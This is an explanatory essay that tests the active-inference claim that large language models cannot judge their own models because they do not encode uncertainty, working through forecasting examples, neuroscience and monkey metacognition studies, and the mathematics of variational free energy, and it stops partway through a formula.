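# Whether a system must represent its own uncertainty to judge how good its model is

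## The claim and the ideas behind it

Active inference is a theory of perception, learning and action associated mainly with the neuroscientist Karl Friston of University College London. It treats a brain, or any other system that keeps itself intact in a changing environment, as having a statistical model of what causes its sensations. The system perceives by updating its beliefs under that model, and it acts by choosing what will bring about the outcomes it prefers or teach it something new. Friston and several collaborators conclude from the theory that an intelligent system has to encode how uncertain it is, and that large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, do not.

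In the August instalment of VERSES's *Karl's Corner* (2025), a company interview series, Friston argued that an efficient system must account for what it does not know, and must therefore "quantify, represent, encode, and store" its uncertainty. Prakash and Friston (2026) argued in *The Infinity of the Brain and the Void of the Machine* that an agent chooses among possible futures partly for the chance to resolve uncertainty, and that this "necessitates the encoding of uncertainty and confidence". Friston, Ramstead and colleagues (2022) had made a more technical version of the argument earlier in *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles*, a white paper on where AI research should go. They wrote that quantifying uncertainty is "particularly important when assessing the evidence for various models of data". The whole argument depends on this link between uncertainty and judging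 models.

The white paper's twenty authors, including Friston, all list the research lab of VERSES, a company that builds active-inference systems, among their affiliations. Friston was chief science officer at VERSES until he resigned, and is now chief scientist at Stanhope AI, which also builds such systems. His co-author Ayush Prakash works for New Sapience, which sells a deterministic alternative to language models.

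### A rain forecaster

A system's model of the world is an internal representation of how its surroundings work that lets it predict them. For example, a forecaster might have to predict each evening whether it will rain in a town the next day. Rain there depends largely on whether a weather front is coming, which the forecaster cannot see. From old records, the forecaster believes that a front arrives on 30% of days, and that rain falls on 90% of days with a front and 10% of days without one.

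Those three numbers make up a generative model, a joint probability distribution over observations (rain or no rain) and their hidden causes (front or no front). The 30% is the prior, the probability of the cause before any observation. The 90% and the 10% are the likelihood, the probability of the observation given each cause. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2025) define a generative model this way in *Active inference and artificial reasoning*.

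The forecaster calculates the chance of rain by averaging over whether there is a front, which gives 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34. The predictive distribution, meaning the probabilities a system assigns to what it will observe next, is therefore 34% rain and 66% no rain. If it rains, the forecaster can use the same numbers to update the probability of a front from 30% to (0.3 × 0.9) / 0.34, or about 79%.

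Suppose a colleague skips the averaging, assumes there is no front because that is more likely, and forecasts a 10% chance of rain. "No front" is a point estimate, meaning a single best value for an unknown quantity. The colleague still has a predictive distribution, because the forecast gives rain a probability, but has no uncertainty about the cause. A system can likewise be uncertain about what it will see without being uncertain about why, and much of the disagreement over language models depends on which kind of uncertainty a critic has in mind.

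Uncertainty also differs by source. Even a forecaster who knew that a front was coming would give rain only a 90% chance. The remaining doubt is aleatoric, meaning that it comes from noise in the world and more knowledge would not remove it. Doubt about whether a front is coming is epistemic, meaning that it comes from the forecaster's own ignorance, and a satellite picture would reduce it. The boundary between the two depends partly on the model, since better instruments might in practice remove doubt that the model treats as aleatoric.

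There is also epistemic doubt about the 90% itself. The figure might rest on ten past fronts, nine of them wet, or on a thousand, nine hundred of them wet. Both records give the same forecast today, but one dry front tomorrow would lower the estimate to 82% with the short record and only to 89.9% with the long one. A forecaster who keeps the 90% but discards the record can't tell how far to adjust the estimate after a new front. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues have their simulated agents keep counts of this kind, one for each pairing of a hidden state with an outcome, so that the agent's memory holds both the estimate and the amount of experience behind it.

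In the white paper, Friston and colleagues distinguish three kinds of uncertainty, using pictures as the example. A blurred pixel is noise in the measurement. Not knowing whether a drawing shows a duck or a rabbit is uncertainty about a hidden cause, like the uncertainty about the front. Not knowing what rabbits look like is uncertainty about how causes produce data, like the uncertainty about the 90%. They say that AI methods that are not probabilistic face all three kinds without representing them explicitly, but may still learn well enough, depending on the data and the task.

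A forecast can also be good or bad as a statement of confidence. A forecaster is calibrated if the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, it should rain on about 30% of the days for which the forecaster said 30%. This is separate from being right about any one day. A writer for the mathematics magazine Plus illustrated the distinction with a doctor who wants a second opinion from an AI system. The doctor would like the system to be right or, failing that, right about how confident to be, because the doctor would consult a human expert after an answer given at 65% but not after one given at 99%. However, a forecaster can be calibrated without distinguishing rainy days from dry ones. In this town, where it rains on 34% of days, a forecaster who says 34% every day is perfectly calibrated.

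A language model works with probabilities too, but over tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It produces text one token at a time. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) describes the training goal as predicting each token from the ones before it by modelling a predictive distribution. The network takes the text so far and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. If "rain", "snow" and "hail" were the only candidates, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 67%, 24% and 9%. The program picks a token, usually by a random draw weighted by these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

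Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns text into scores, to give higher probability to the tokens that really came next in the training text. When training ends, each weight has a single value, so the weights are point estimates, while the output is a predictive distribution. This makes a language model more like the colleague than the forecaster, at least on the surface. The 67% is the probability that the word "rain" comes next in text of this sort, not a weather forecast, and it reflects both what the network has picked up about weather and how people tend to write about it.

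### The argument in steps

With these terms in place, the reasoning that leads from represented uncertainty to a verdict on understanding looks like this:

1. To judge how good a model is, one must assess the evidence for it.
2. Assessing that evidence requires probability distributions over whatever the model leaves unknown.
3. A system that judges its own model must hold those distributions itself.
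4. Large language models do not hold them.
5. A system understands something only if it can judge its own model of that thing.

So large language models do not understand.

The argument is a reconstruction, since none of the texts discussed here contains all five steps. The conclusion follows if the premises are true and each key word keeps the same meaning throughout, but some steps are better supported than others.

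Premise 1 is the best supported. Model evidence, also called marginal likelihood, is the probability a model gives to the data after averaging over its unknowns. On a rainy day, the evidence for the forecaster's model is 0.34. A rival model that expects fronts on 60% of days, but is otherwise identical, gives rain a probability of 0.58, so the rain favours the rival by a factor of about 1.7. In the 2025 paper, Friston and colleagues define the best model as the one with the highest model evidence. The white paper makes the stronger claim that model evidence is the only thing a system needs to optimise.

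Premise 2 is close to true by definition. The 0.34 is an average that weights "front" by 0.3 and "no front" by 0.7, so it can't be computed without those weights. The colleague's 10% is a different quantity, the probability of rain given a guess. For models with many unknowns, the exact average is impractical to compute, so active inference replaces it with a computable bound called variational free energy. The white paper's wording, "particularly important", is weaker than "required". Premise 2 doesn't rule out good ways to judge a model without using its evidence, if there are any, so premise 1 has to.

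Premise 3 is that the system itself must hold the probability distributions. This needs its own defence, because a statistician could work out the evidence for the forecaster's model without the forecaster knowing what evidence is. Friston's "encode, and store" plainly refers to the system itself. In the white paper's version, which is the most specific, the parts of an intelligent machine must pass one another the parameters of probability distributions. These include the precision (inverse variance) of each belief, which serves as the confidence attached to it. But the same passage ends with the prediction that machines built this way will "appear to quantify their uncertainty", which is a weaker condition than quantifying it.

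Friston states premise 4 flatly in a podcast interview, No Way Out's *Karl Friston Decodes the Real OODA Loop*. He says language models "don't encode uncertainty", and so "don't know what they don't know", though he had just asked the hosts not to take his views on the AI industry too seriously. Prakash and Friston make the broader claim that these systems have "no world model in the first place". Neither text addresses the objection that a language model computes a probability distribution over the next token at every step. Premise 4 can survive this objection only if the missing distributions are over something else, perhaps the causes behind the text or the network's own weights.

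The premise is partly right about the weights. Highfield (2026), writing in *How Science Works* from outside the active-inference field, complains that weather forecasts come with probabilities and experimental results with error bars, while neural networks lack anything comparable. He reports a new method, by Peter Coveney and Wouter Edeling, for estimating how uncertainty in a trained network's weights affects some of its predictions. Researchers have to add such an estimate separately because ordinary training produces only a single value for each weight. Nobody has yet shown that the method can detect a chatbot's fabrications.

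Not everyone who works with the theory accepts premise 4, and some who criticise language models do so on other grounds. The white paper cites a result that all canonical neural networks minimise free energy, which makes it harder to claim that such networks have no probabilistic beliefs at all. Kulveit, in *Bridging Predictive Minds*, argues that language models lack a tight loop between acting and perceiving the effects of their acts, but otherwise fit the active-inference picture. *Can LLMs Acquire Human-Like World Models?* (2026) presents a free-energy case against language models that "seems straightforward" at first glance. That case also rests on their lack of contact with the environment, and unrepresented uncertainty plays no part in it.

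Premise 5 has the least support in the texts. Several of them deny that language models understand, but for other reasons. In StarTalk's *The Simulation Within with Karl Friston*, Friston says the models' fluency easily gives an "illusion" of understanding. He argues that they lack the right kind of generative model to recognise a ball in a new setting, because they have never had to move about and select their own data. The white paper observes that programs trained to write prompts for language models often arrive at nonsense strings, and infers that the models do not understand English as people do. Prakash and Friston call it "marketing" to say that AI understands, until a machine can act, predict, be corrected and bear the consequences. Their essay does not connect being corrected, which happens to a system, with the system's own act of judging its model.

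The podcast interview comes closest to giving the full argument. Friston reasons that a system that does not encode uncertainty cannot evaluate information gain or risk, that a system that cannot evaluate those cannot act intelligently, and that language models can therefore only generate content. His conclusion is about agency, however. To extend it to understanding, a defender would need premise 5 or something like it, and would have to supply reasons for that premise.

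### Scoring, doubting and choosing

"Judge a model" covers at least three activities, which happen at different times and require different capabilities, but the reconstruction treats them as one.

Scoring comes after the outcome is known. A standard score is surprise, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened. On a rainy day the forecaster's surprise is −ln 0.34, or 1.08, and the colleague's is −ln 0.10, or 2.30. On dry days the colleague does better, with 0.11 against the forecaster's 0.42. If it really rains on 34% of days, the forecaster averages 0.64 over the long run and the colleague 0.85, so the forecaster has the better model. A clerk with a list of forecasts and a rain gauge could work this out without knowing any meteorology or consulting either forecaster. Language model training computes the same score at every token, using the probability the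 network gave to the token that came next.

To doubt a prediction before the outcome is known, a system needs access to some information about the state of its own knowledge. Suppose two weather forecasters both give an event a 90% chance, one based on ten past fronts and the other on a thousand. They will get identical scores whatever happens, but only the forecaster with the shorter record has reason to distrust the figure beforehand. Friston denies that language models have this ability to doubt when he says they do not know what they do not know.

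Choosing means deciding what to observe next to find out which model is right. Suppose the forecaster gives equal credence to two theories, that fronts bring the rain and that west wind brings it. On a day with both a front and a west wind, both theories give rain a 90% probability, so the result can't help the forecaster decide between them. On a day with a front and an east wind, the front theory gives 90% and the wind theory 10%. Checking the rain gauge that day yields an expected 0.53 bits of information about which theory is true, out of the 1 bit needed to be certain. The calculation needs a credence for each theory. A forecaster who is certain of one theory computes an expected gain of zero for every possible observation, and so by that measure has nothing to investigate. In the 2025 paper, Friston and colleagues build agents that choose in this way, which they describe as "seeking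 observations that best disambiguate competing hypotheses".

The premises draw on all three activities. Model evidence, in premises 1 and 2, is a score for data already in hand. The remark about not knowing what one does not know, offered in support of premise 4, is about doubt. Prakash and Friston's case for encoding uncertainty and the podcast's discussion of information gain are both about choice. An argument that shifts from scoring to doubting does not establish its conclusion, even if every premise is true on some reading, so a defender has to keep to one activity throughout.

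If judging means scoring, premise 3 is doubtful, because the clerk can do it. If it means choosing, premises 2 and 3 look strong, but premise 5 is very demanding, since a retired meteorologist who no longer plans observations still understands fronts. Doubting is probably the best candidate, because someone who cannot tell knowledge from guesswork on a subject does seem to understand it less well. But premise 4 then becomes an empirical claim about what language models represent internally and whether they use it, which the mathematics of model evidence will not settle.

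Some experimental results support distinguishing between acquiring evidence and integrating it into a decision. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar and Torre (2026) gave people and a broad set of language models a task that separates the two, and compared both groups with an optimal policy. Extended reasoning greatly improved how well the models integrated evidence, but only modestly improved how well they chose what to sample.

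## What counts as representing uncertainty

Checking whether language models encode uncertainty requires first deciding what encoding it would involve. "Encoding uncertainty" can refer to at least five conditions, and a system can meet some of them but not others.

1. Observer uncertainty: someone outside the system is unsure about it, or about what its readings mean.
2. Error information: some state of the system varies with how wrong it is likely to be, so that anyone who knew the state could predict its errors better.
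3. First-order uncertainty: the system holds probabilities for alternative states of the world, such as 30% for a front and 70% for no front. The numbers total 1, and they change with the evidence.
4. Second-order uncertainty: the system holds an estimate of how reliable its own beliefs or model are, for example that its forecasts of fronts are wrong one time in five.
5. Use: the system's estimate of uncertainty affects what it does, so that changing the estimate alone would change the behaviour.

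Even a thermometer can meet the first two conditions. If the maker prints "accurate to half a degree" on the box, that is observer uncertainty, because nothing inside the thermometer corresponds to the half degree. If the thermometer is also less accurate in hard frost, its reading carries error information, because errors are larger at a reading of −30 than at 20. But the thermometer has no states that represent alternative temperatures and no estimate of its own reliability.

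A network that outputs 0.7 for rain is a harder case. The output carries information about error if the network is wrong more often when it outputs 0.7 than when it outputs 0.99, but not if it outputs 0.7 every day. Whether the 0.7 is first-order uncertainty depends on whether it responds to evidence about rain and whether anything uses it as the chance of rain. The softmax function makes the outputs sum to 1 even in an untrained network, so that sum is little evidence that they represent uncertainty. Keeling and Street (2024) discuss the same difficulty for chatbots in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*. When a model assigns a 75% probability to the word "True" after a statement, some researchers take the model to be 75% confident in the statement. Keeling and Street think it plausible that language models have degrees of confidence, but they find the evidence inconclusive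 and doubt that such techniques measure confidence reliably.

Engineers often train several networks separately on the same task and average their outputs. This is called an ensemble. Suppose five networks give the probability of rain as 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 on Monday, and all five give 0.6 on Tuesday. The program outputs 60% on both days. Monday's disagreement may be a good sign that the forecast is unreliable, but if only an engineer looks at it, the system has information about its error that it does not use. The system would use that information if an engineer added a line of code to withhold the forecast whenever the networks disagree widely, and the networks themselves would not have to change.

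When a monkey declines a difficult trial in an experiment, some internal state guides its choice. The dispute is over whether that state is an estimate of the monkey's own reliability or only a weak belief about the world.

### The dispute over brains

Neuroscientists disagree about whether brains represent uncertainty. In a common experiment, a person or a monkey sees a grating, a pattern of parallel stripes, and judges its tilt. Walker, Pohl and colleagues (2022) point out in *Studying the neural representations of uncertainty* that uncertainty is an unusual thing to look for in neural activity, because it is a property of the observer's beliefs rather than of the grating. It depends on the observer's generative model as well as on the image.

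One proposal is the probabilistic population code, in which the same neural activity carries both an estimate and its uncertainty. Each neuron in a population responds most to one tilt and less to tilts further away. Because neurons are noisy, any pattern of spikes is compatible with a range of tilts, some more likely than others. In an idealised version, each neuron's response falls off in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 degrees, the neurons' preferred tilts are evenly spread, and their spikes are random and independent. The best estimate is the average preferred tilt of the neurons that fired, with each neuron counted once per spike. Its standard deviation is 20 degrees divided by the square root of the number of spikes, so four spikes give a standard deviation of 10 degrees and sixteen give 5.

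On a sampling account, by contrast, the activity at each moment stands for one guess drawn from the distribution. The spread of these guesses represents the uncertainty, which is higher if they range from 30 to 60 degrees than if they range from 44 to 46. *How does the brain compute with probabilities?* (Haefner, Savin and colleagues, 2024) discusses these two proposals and a third, distributed distributional codes, in which neurons encode averages of various functions of the unknown quantity.

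Walker and colleagues apply four criteria to claims that some neural activity represents uncertainty. Sensitivity means that the activity varies with the uncertainty. Specificity means that it still does so when researchers hold related features fixed. For instance, people are less certain about the tilt of a faint grating, so neurons that responded only to contrast would seem to track uncertainty. Invariance means that the activity stays the same despite irrelevant differences, such as whether the animal saw or smelled the stimulus. Functionality means that the activity affects behaviour. All four are matters of degree. The ensemble's disagreement could meet the first three criteria and still fail on functionality.

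Some experiments do well by these standards. In one that Walker and colleagues describe, Geurts and colleagues used brain scans to reconstruct a probability distribution over tilts from activity in the visual cortex. People reported being less certain on trials where the distribution was wider. In other studies, of people and of monkeys, the reconstructed uncertainty predicted behaviour even when the image stayed the same, so image contrast can't explain the result. Masset and colleagues measured how long rats would wait for a reward after a decision, and found activity in the orbitofrontal cortex that met all four criteria. But Walker and colleagues warn that internal processes such as attention could produce some of these correlations.

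In *If perception is probabilistic, why doesn't it seem probabilistic?* (2018), the philosopher Ned Block doubts that the results show that the brain represents probabilities. He observes that neurons tuned to vertical stripes also respond to stripes tilted by 30 degrees, yet vertical stripes seen clearly don't look tilted. He explains this by proposing that groups of neurons compete, and that the strongest group wins or similar groups merge. The uncertainty that experimenters describe may then be the degree of competition between these groups. That competition need not represent a probability, just as a wrestling match need not represent one even though the stronger wrestler will probably win.

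Behaviour that suits an uncertain situation is not enough to show that a system represents uncertainty. Block's best example is a study of pea plants in which researchers divided each plant's roots between a pot with a constant supply of nutrients and a pot with a fluctuating one. The plants grew more root in the constant pot when nutrients were plentiful and more in the fluctuating pot when nutrients were scarce, as a theory of sensible risk-taking predicts. But a pea plant has no nervous system, and nobody has found a representation of uncertainty in it.

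*Is perception probabilistic?* (Rahnev, Block and colleagues, 2021) is a debate between two defenders of probabilistic perception and two sceptics, including Block. The sceptics described an imaginary single-celled organism that moves forward whenever the sum of its two sensors passes a threshold. One sensor detects food, and the other detects a molecule that happens to be more common when the first sensor is accurate. An observer could describe the organism as approaching food only when it is sure, although it has no model of where food might be. The defenders relied partly on the visual experiments, in which people's decisions changed with the uncertainty even though the brain's best estimate of the tilt stayed the same. Whatever makes the decision must therefore have access to more than a point estimate.

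The defenders are right about that, and the sceptics largely accept it. The sceptics themselves propose that perception delivers a best guess and a value for how uncertain it is. The two sides still disagree about whether the brain holds a full probability distribution, and the evidence does not settle it. This may matter less to the active-inference argument than it seems, because a mean and a precision completely specify a bell-shaped distribution. A best guess with an uncertainty value could therefore do the same job, provided that the system uses the value as a precision, for example by giving less weight to less certain guesses when it combines them. The organism's second sensor can only add to a sum, so it can't do this job, and the organism could not also use it to decide whether to sniff again.

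### Animals that decline a test

In the 1990s, the psychologist J. David Smith and colleagues trained monkeys to judge whether a box on a screen contained a dense or a sparse pattern of dots. A correct answer earned food and a wrong one brought a delay, but the monkeys could also make a third response to skip the trial. They used it mostly near the boundary between dense and sparse, where they made the most mistakes. People given the task behaved similarly.

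The monkeys could have produced this result simply by learning to treat middling patterns as a third category. Robert Hampton's *Rhesus monkeys know when they remember* (2001) avoided the problem by testing memory. A monkey saw a picture and, after a delay, could either take a memory test for a good reward or decline it for a poorer but certain one. On some trials it had to take the test. The monkeys did better on the tests they chose than on the ones they had to take, so they were declining tests they were more likely to fail. Nothing on the screen could have guided them when they chose, because the test pictures had not yet appeared.

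The philosopher Peter Carruthers replied that such animals need only first-order beliefs and desires of varying strength. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 to the monkey, a wrong one −1 and skipping 0.3. If the monkey gives "dense" a 55% chance, answering is worth 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10 on average, so it should skip. At 90%, answering is worth 0.80, so it should answer. The calculation uses the strength of the monkey's belief about the box, but no belief about that belief. The reply extends to memory, since a faded memory can simply be a weak belief about which picture appeared.

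This explanation seems to be a good reply to the claim that declining a trial shows second-order uncertainty. But it depends on graded beliefs, so it supports the claim that monkeys have and use first-order uncertainty. It can also account for a result that might seem to favour a separate sense of confidence. Komura and colleagues temporarily silenced neurons in a monkey's pulvinar, a region deep in the brain, and the monkey declined more trials, although its judgements of motion were as accurate as before. If silencing the neurons weakened a 70% belief to 60%, the monkey would have more reason to decline, but would still give the same answer if it didn't.

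### Detecting one's own mistake

People often realise they have pressed the wrong button without being told. *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making* (Fleming and Daw, 2017) compares three ways a system might judge its own decisions, and only some of them would let it notice such a mistake on its own.

Suppose an observer watches dots drift either left or right on a screen. The observer's brain produces an internal reading that averages −1 for leftward motion and +1 for rightward motion, with a standard deviation of 1. The observer answers "right" if the reading is positive and "left" if it is negative, and is correct about 84% of the time. On one trial the dots drift right, but the reading is −0.2, so the observer answers "left".

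A first-order system bases its confidence on the same reading as its decision. Here, the reading gives "left" a 60% chance of being correct. This confidence can never fall below 50%, because any reading that favoured "right" would have produced the answer "right". The system can be unsure enough to decline a trial, but it can't conclude that it has made a mistake.

A post-decisional system keeps collecting evidence after it answers. If a second, independent reading of +1.0 arrives, the two readings together lower the chance that "left" is correct to 17%, and the system detects the mistake. If no second reading arrives, its confidence stays at 60%.

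A second-order system bases its confidence on a reading that is separate from the decision reading but related to it. Suppose that on the same trial this second reading is +1.0, is as noisy as the decision reading, and has a correlation of 0.6 with it. Based on this reading alone, there is a 12% chance that "left" is correct. But the system also uses the fact that it answered "left". That answer is evidence that the decision reading was negative, and negative readings are more common when the dots are moving left, so the chance rises to 34%. This is still below 50%, so the system concludes that it has probably made a mistake. If no further evidence arrives after the answer, it is the only one of the three systems that reaches this conclusion.

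To do this, the second-order system needs estimates of how noisy each of its two readings is and how closely they are related. Those are facts about the system rather than the dots, so this is clearly second-order uncertainty. In Fleming and Daw's simulations, giving the system wrong estimates made it overconfident or underconfident without changing its decisions. If the system's separate reading matches the decision reading exactly, it becomes a first-order system and can no longer detect its mistakes.

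All three models predict that as the motion gets clearer, average confidence rises on correct trials and falls on incorrect ones, so finding that pattern in an animal would not show which kind of system it has. But only the second-order model predicts that the act of answering affects confidence when no new evidence arrives. Fleming and Daw cite an anagram experiment that fits this prediction, in which people's confidence ratings distinguished their correct answers from their errors better when they gave the ratings after answering than before. In another experiment, magnetic stimulation of a brain area that prepares movements changed people's confidence without changing their accuracy. Fleming and Daw do not claim that all confidence works this way, but their models suggest that checking whether a monkey or a machine can flag an error it has just made, with no new information, is a better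 test than offering it the chance to decline to answer.

### Inferring "as if"

Work on the free-energy principle, the mathematical theory behind active inference, often attributes beliefs to a system without any such test. Researchers in this field describe a brain as behaving "as if" it were making inferences. In *The Physics of ‘As If’*, Friston explains that the phrase refers to a mathematical equivalence, in that the equations for the brain's activity can also be read as equations for updating beliefs under a generative model. He compares this to treating the moon as a sphere, which is exact for describing its motion but inadequate for planning a landing. He argues that describing neurons as making inferences is likewise exact at a suitable scale.

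A single artificial neuron can compute the rain forecaster's probability of a front. Many neural networks use the sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + *e*^−*x*), which converts any total input *x* into a number between 0 and 1. Suppose a neuron with this function receives a constant input of −0.85, plus 2.20 if it is raining or −2.20 if it is dry. On a rainy day the total is 1.35 and the output is 0.79, which is the forecaster's probability of a front after seeing rain. The two match because −0.85 is the logarithm of the prior odds, 0.3 / 0.7, and 2.20 is the logarithm of 0.9 / 0.1. On a dry day the output is about 0.05, which is also the correct probability.

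Isomura, Shimazaki and Friston (2022) prove a much more general result in *Canonical neural networks perform active inference*. Their canonical networks have two layers of neurons with sigmoid responses, and a chemical signal that adjusts learning based on later results. They assume that neural activity and connection strengths both change to reduce a single cost function. They show that this cost function has the same form as variational free energy for a particular generative model, apart from a term that becomes negligible over time. First-layer activity then corresponds to probabilities of hidden states, connection strengths to beliefs about how those states produce observations, and adjustments to the firing thresholds to priors.

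Taken literally, this implies that quite ordinary networks have uncertain beliefs. Isomura and colleagues go further, citing a theorem from decision theory to argue that every neural network that reduces a cost function can be read as Bayesian in this way, if suitable priors are attributed to it. Language models are not canonical networks, but training one does minimise a cost function, the average surprisal of the next token, so the broader claim seems to cover them, at least during training.

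The reading is generous because it leaves so much open. As Isomura and colleagues acknowledge, the theorem shows that some suitable generative model exists without specifying which one. The priors are also flexible, so a network that makes poor decisions can count as reasoning perfectly from mistaken priors. The neuron's 0.79 is the probability of a weather front only because of what its inputs are connected to. The same neuron, with the same numbers, could be part of a device that has nothing to do with weather.

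An as-if description can still be scientifically useful. *Experimental validation of the free-energy principle with in vitro neural networks* applied the equivalence to living neurons to predict experimental data. Two hidden sources switched on and off at random and determined 32 inputs. Half of the inputs copied the first source 75% of the time and the second source 25% of the time, and the other half did the reverse. The neurons' task was to separate the two sources from these mixed inputs. A translation that predicts how real cells learn is more than a relabelling, but Block could accept every such prediction and still treat the probabilities as the scientist's way of describing the cells.

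This is a problem for critics who use the free-energy principle to argue that language models do not encode uncertainty. If an as-if reading is enough, then ordinary networks encode uncertainty, and the critics have no clear reason to exclude language models. If it is not enough, then the equivalence does not show that brains encode uncertainty either. The critics would need experimental evidence of the kind Walker and colleagues review, and would have to apply the same standard to machines.

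The right standard depends on which part of the argument it serves. First-order uncertainty is enough for calculating model evidence, provided that the system itself uses the probabilities. Assessing Friston's complaint that language models "don't know what they don't know" requires a stricter standard. The system needs an internal state that differs between its reliable and unreliable beliefs, even when its best guess and the obvious features of the input are the same. Other parts of the system must respond to that state, so that changing it alone would affect whether the system answers, checks or asks for help. An active-inference agent's explicit precision estimates are a candidate, but the standard does not require an explicit probability distribution or a dedicated component. The thermometer fails this standard, and so does the ensemble whose disagreement only the engineer reads. Researchers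 can test whether a language model meets it by looking for such a state in the network and altering it.

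## How free energy scores a model

According to premise 2, assessing the evidence for a model requires probability distributions over whatever the model leaves unknown. Active inference assesses this evidence by computing variational free energy, so the equations for free energy show how far premise 2 is true and which distributions the assessment needs.

An observer sees a wet street in the morning and wonders whether it rained overnight. The observer's generative model gives rain a prior probability of 0.2. It gives a wet street a probability of 0.9 if it rained and 0.1 if it didn't, since a street-cleaning lorry sometimes comes past. The overall probability of a wet street is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26, so the surprise is −ln 0.26, or 1.347 nats. (A nat is the unit of surprise for natural logarithms, and equals about 1.44 bits.) The posterior probability of rain, meaning its probability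 given the wet street, is 0.18 / 0.26, or 0.692.

The sum for the wet street has only two terms, but the number of terms grows exponentially with the number of unknowns. A model with 80 unknowns, each with ten possible values, needs a sum of 10^80 terms, about the number of electrons in the universe, as de Vries points out in *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026). Free energy replaces this sum with a search for a good belief.

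### A bound on surprise

Let *s* stand for the hidden cause, *o* for the observation, and *q*(*s*) for any belief about the cause, good or bad. Variational free energy is

F = KL[q(s) ‖ p(s)] − E_q[ln p(o|s)]

E_q means an average weighted by the belief *q*. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. It is the average, under the first distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio of the first probability to the second. The divergence of the belief from the prior is the complexity. The average of ln p(o|s) is the accuracy, which is higher when the belief gives more probability to causes that make the observation likely.

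Three steps connect this definition to surprise.

1. Writing the divergence out as an average gives F = E_q[ln q(s) − ln p(s) − ln p(o|s)].
2. The product p(s)p(o|s) is the joint probability of the cause and the observation, which also equals p(s|o)p(o). Substituting gives F = E_q[ln q(s) − ln p(s|o) − ln p(o)].
3. The last term does not depend on the cause, so it comes out of the average. This leaves F = KL[q(s) ‖ p(s|o)] − ln p(o).

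Free energy is therefore the surprise plus the divergence between the belief and the exact posterior. The divergence is the average of ln(p/q) under *q* with its sign reversed, and it is never negative. Since ln x is never greater than x − 1, the average of ln(p/q) is at most the average of p/q − 1, which is at most zero. So F is never below −ln p(o), and equals it only when the belief is the exact posterior.

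Computing F from the definition requires only the prior, the likelihood and a belief. A system can therefore start with a rough belief and adjust it to lower F, without computing p(o). If F reaches its lowest possible value, the belief equals the posterior and F equals the surprise. Machine-learning researchers usually work with −F, which they call the evidence lower bound.

The table gives the free energy of four beliefs about the wet street, in nats.

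| Belief that it rained | Complexity | Accuracy | Free energy | Excess over surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.223 | −2.303 | 2.526 | 1.179 |
| 20% (the prior) | 0 | −1.863 | 1.863 | 0.516 |
| 69.2% (the posterior) | 0.566 | −0.781 | 1.347 | 0 |
| 100% | 1.609 | −0.105 | 1.715 | 0.368 |

An observer who is certain that it rained has a belief with no spread, but the formula still gives it a score. That score, 1.715, exceeds the surprise by 0.368, which is −ln 0.692. It is still better than the score for staying at 20%, a belief with plenty of spread. Free energy measures how close a belief is to the posterior, so uncertainty improves the score only if it brings the belief closer.

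The excess can still lead to a wrong judgement about the model. Suppose a rival model has no hidden causes and simply gives a wet street a 22% chance every morning, for a surprise of 1.514. The evidence favours the rain model, by 0.26 to 0.22. But an observer who is certain of rain computes a free energy of 1.715 for the rain model and 1.514 for the rival, and so wrongly prefers the rival. Parr, Pezzulo and colleagues (2025) write in *Five Fristonian Formulae*, a tribute to Friston's work, that the difference in free energy between two hypotheses is the only test statistic anyone need consider. That difference is a reliable guide to the evidence only if the excess is small for both models, or about the same.

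De Vries would accept the observer's preference. He treats the excess as a "solution cost" and argues that a model with high evidence may be less useful in practice than one that an agent can reason with more easily. This is a reasonable way to choose a model for practical use, but it doesn't show which model the data support. The excess is also a poor measure of how much computation a method uses. It depends only on how wrong the final belief is, so a slow method and a fast one that reach the same belief get the same score.

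Even the observer who is certain of rain relies on some uncertainty, since the calculation uses the prior of 0.2. But for the colleague who always assumed there was no front, the prior and the belief both give "no front" a probability of 1, so the complexity is zero and free energy is just the surprise of the forecast, 2.30 on a rainy day. Free energy can therefore be computed for a model with no uncertainty about causes, as long as the model still gives probabilities for observations.

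### The cost of extra detail

Minimising free energy means trading accuracy against complexity. Suppose a coin lands heads 40 times in 70 tosses. In one model, the coin is fair. This model has no unknowns, so its complexity is zero, and its accuracy is 70 × ln 0.5, or −48.52. In a more flexible model, the chance of heads is unknown, and every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely before the tosses. After the tosses, the belief centres on 57%, with a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points.

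The flexible model fits slightly better, with an accuracy of −48.29. But its belief moved a long way from the prior, which gives it a complexity of 1.43 and a free energy of 49.72, against 48.52 for the fair coin. These beliefs are exact posteriors, so the difference of 1.20 is a difference in log evidence, and the data favour the fair coin by a factor of about 3.3. If 700 tosses had given 400 heads, the same proportion, there would have been enough data to justify the extra detail, and the evidence would have favoured the flexible model by a factor of about 60.

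In the white paper, Friston and colleagues describe this trade-off as a version of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations. They say it limits overfitting, which happens when a model fits chance details of past data so closely that it predicts new data badly.

The protection depends on where the prior comes from. Someone who looks at the 70 tosses first could propose a model that fixes the chance of heads at exactly 4/7. Its complexity is zero and its free energy is 47.80, so it beats both other models. In general, if researchers adjust a prior to maximise the evidence without restricting its form, the prior collapses to a single point at the best-fitting value (Friston and Penny, 2011, *Post hoc Bayesian model selection*). Selecting for high evidence alone therefore does not favour models that are uncertain about their parameters. A model needs a spread-out prior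 because whoever sets the prior doesn't yet know the parameter values.

### Points on a continuous scale

Being certain of rain has a finite complexity, ln(1/0.2) or 1.609, because the prior gave rain a probability of 0.2. For a continuous quantity, such as the temperature at noon tomorrow, a smooth prior spreads its probability over infinitely many values, so each exact value has a probability of zero. Being certain of one exact value therefore has infinite complexity.

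The cost grows as a belief narrows. Suppose the prior is a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the belief is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The complexity is

ln(1/σ) + (σ² + μ² − 1)/2

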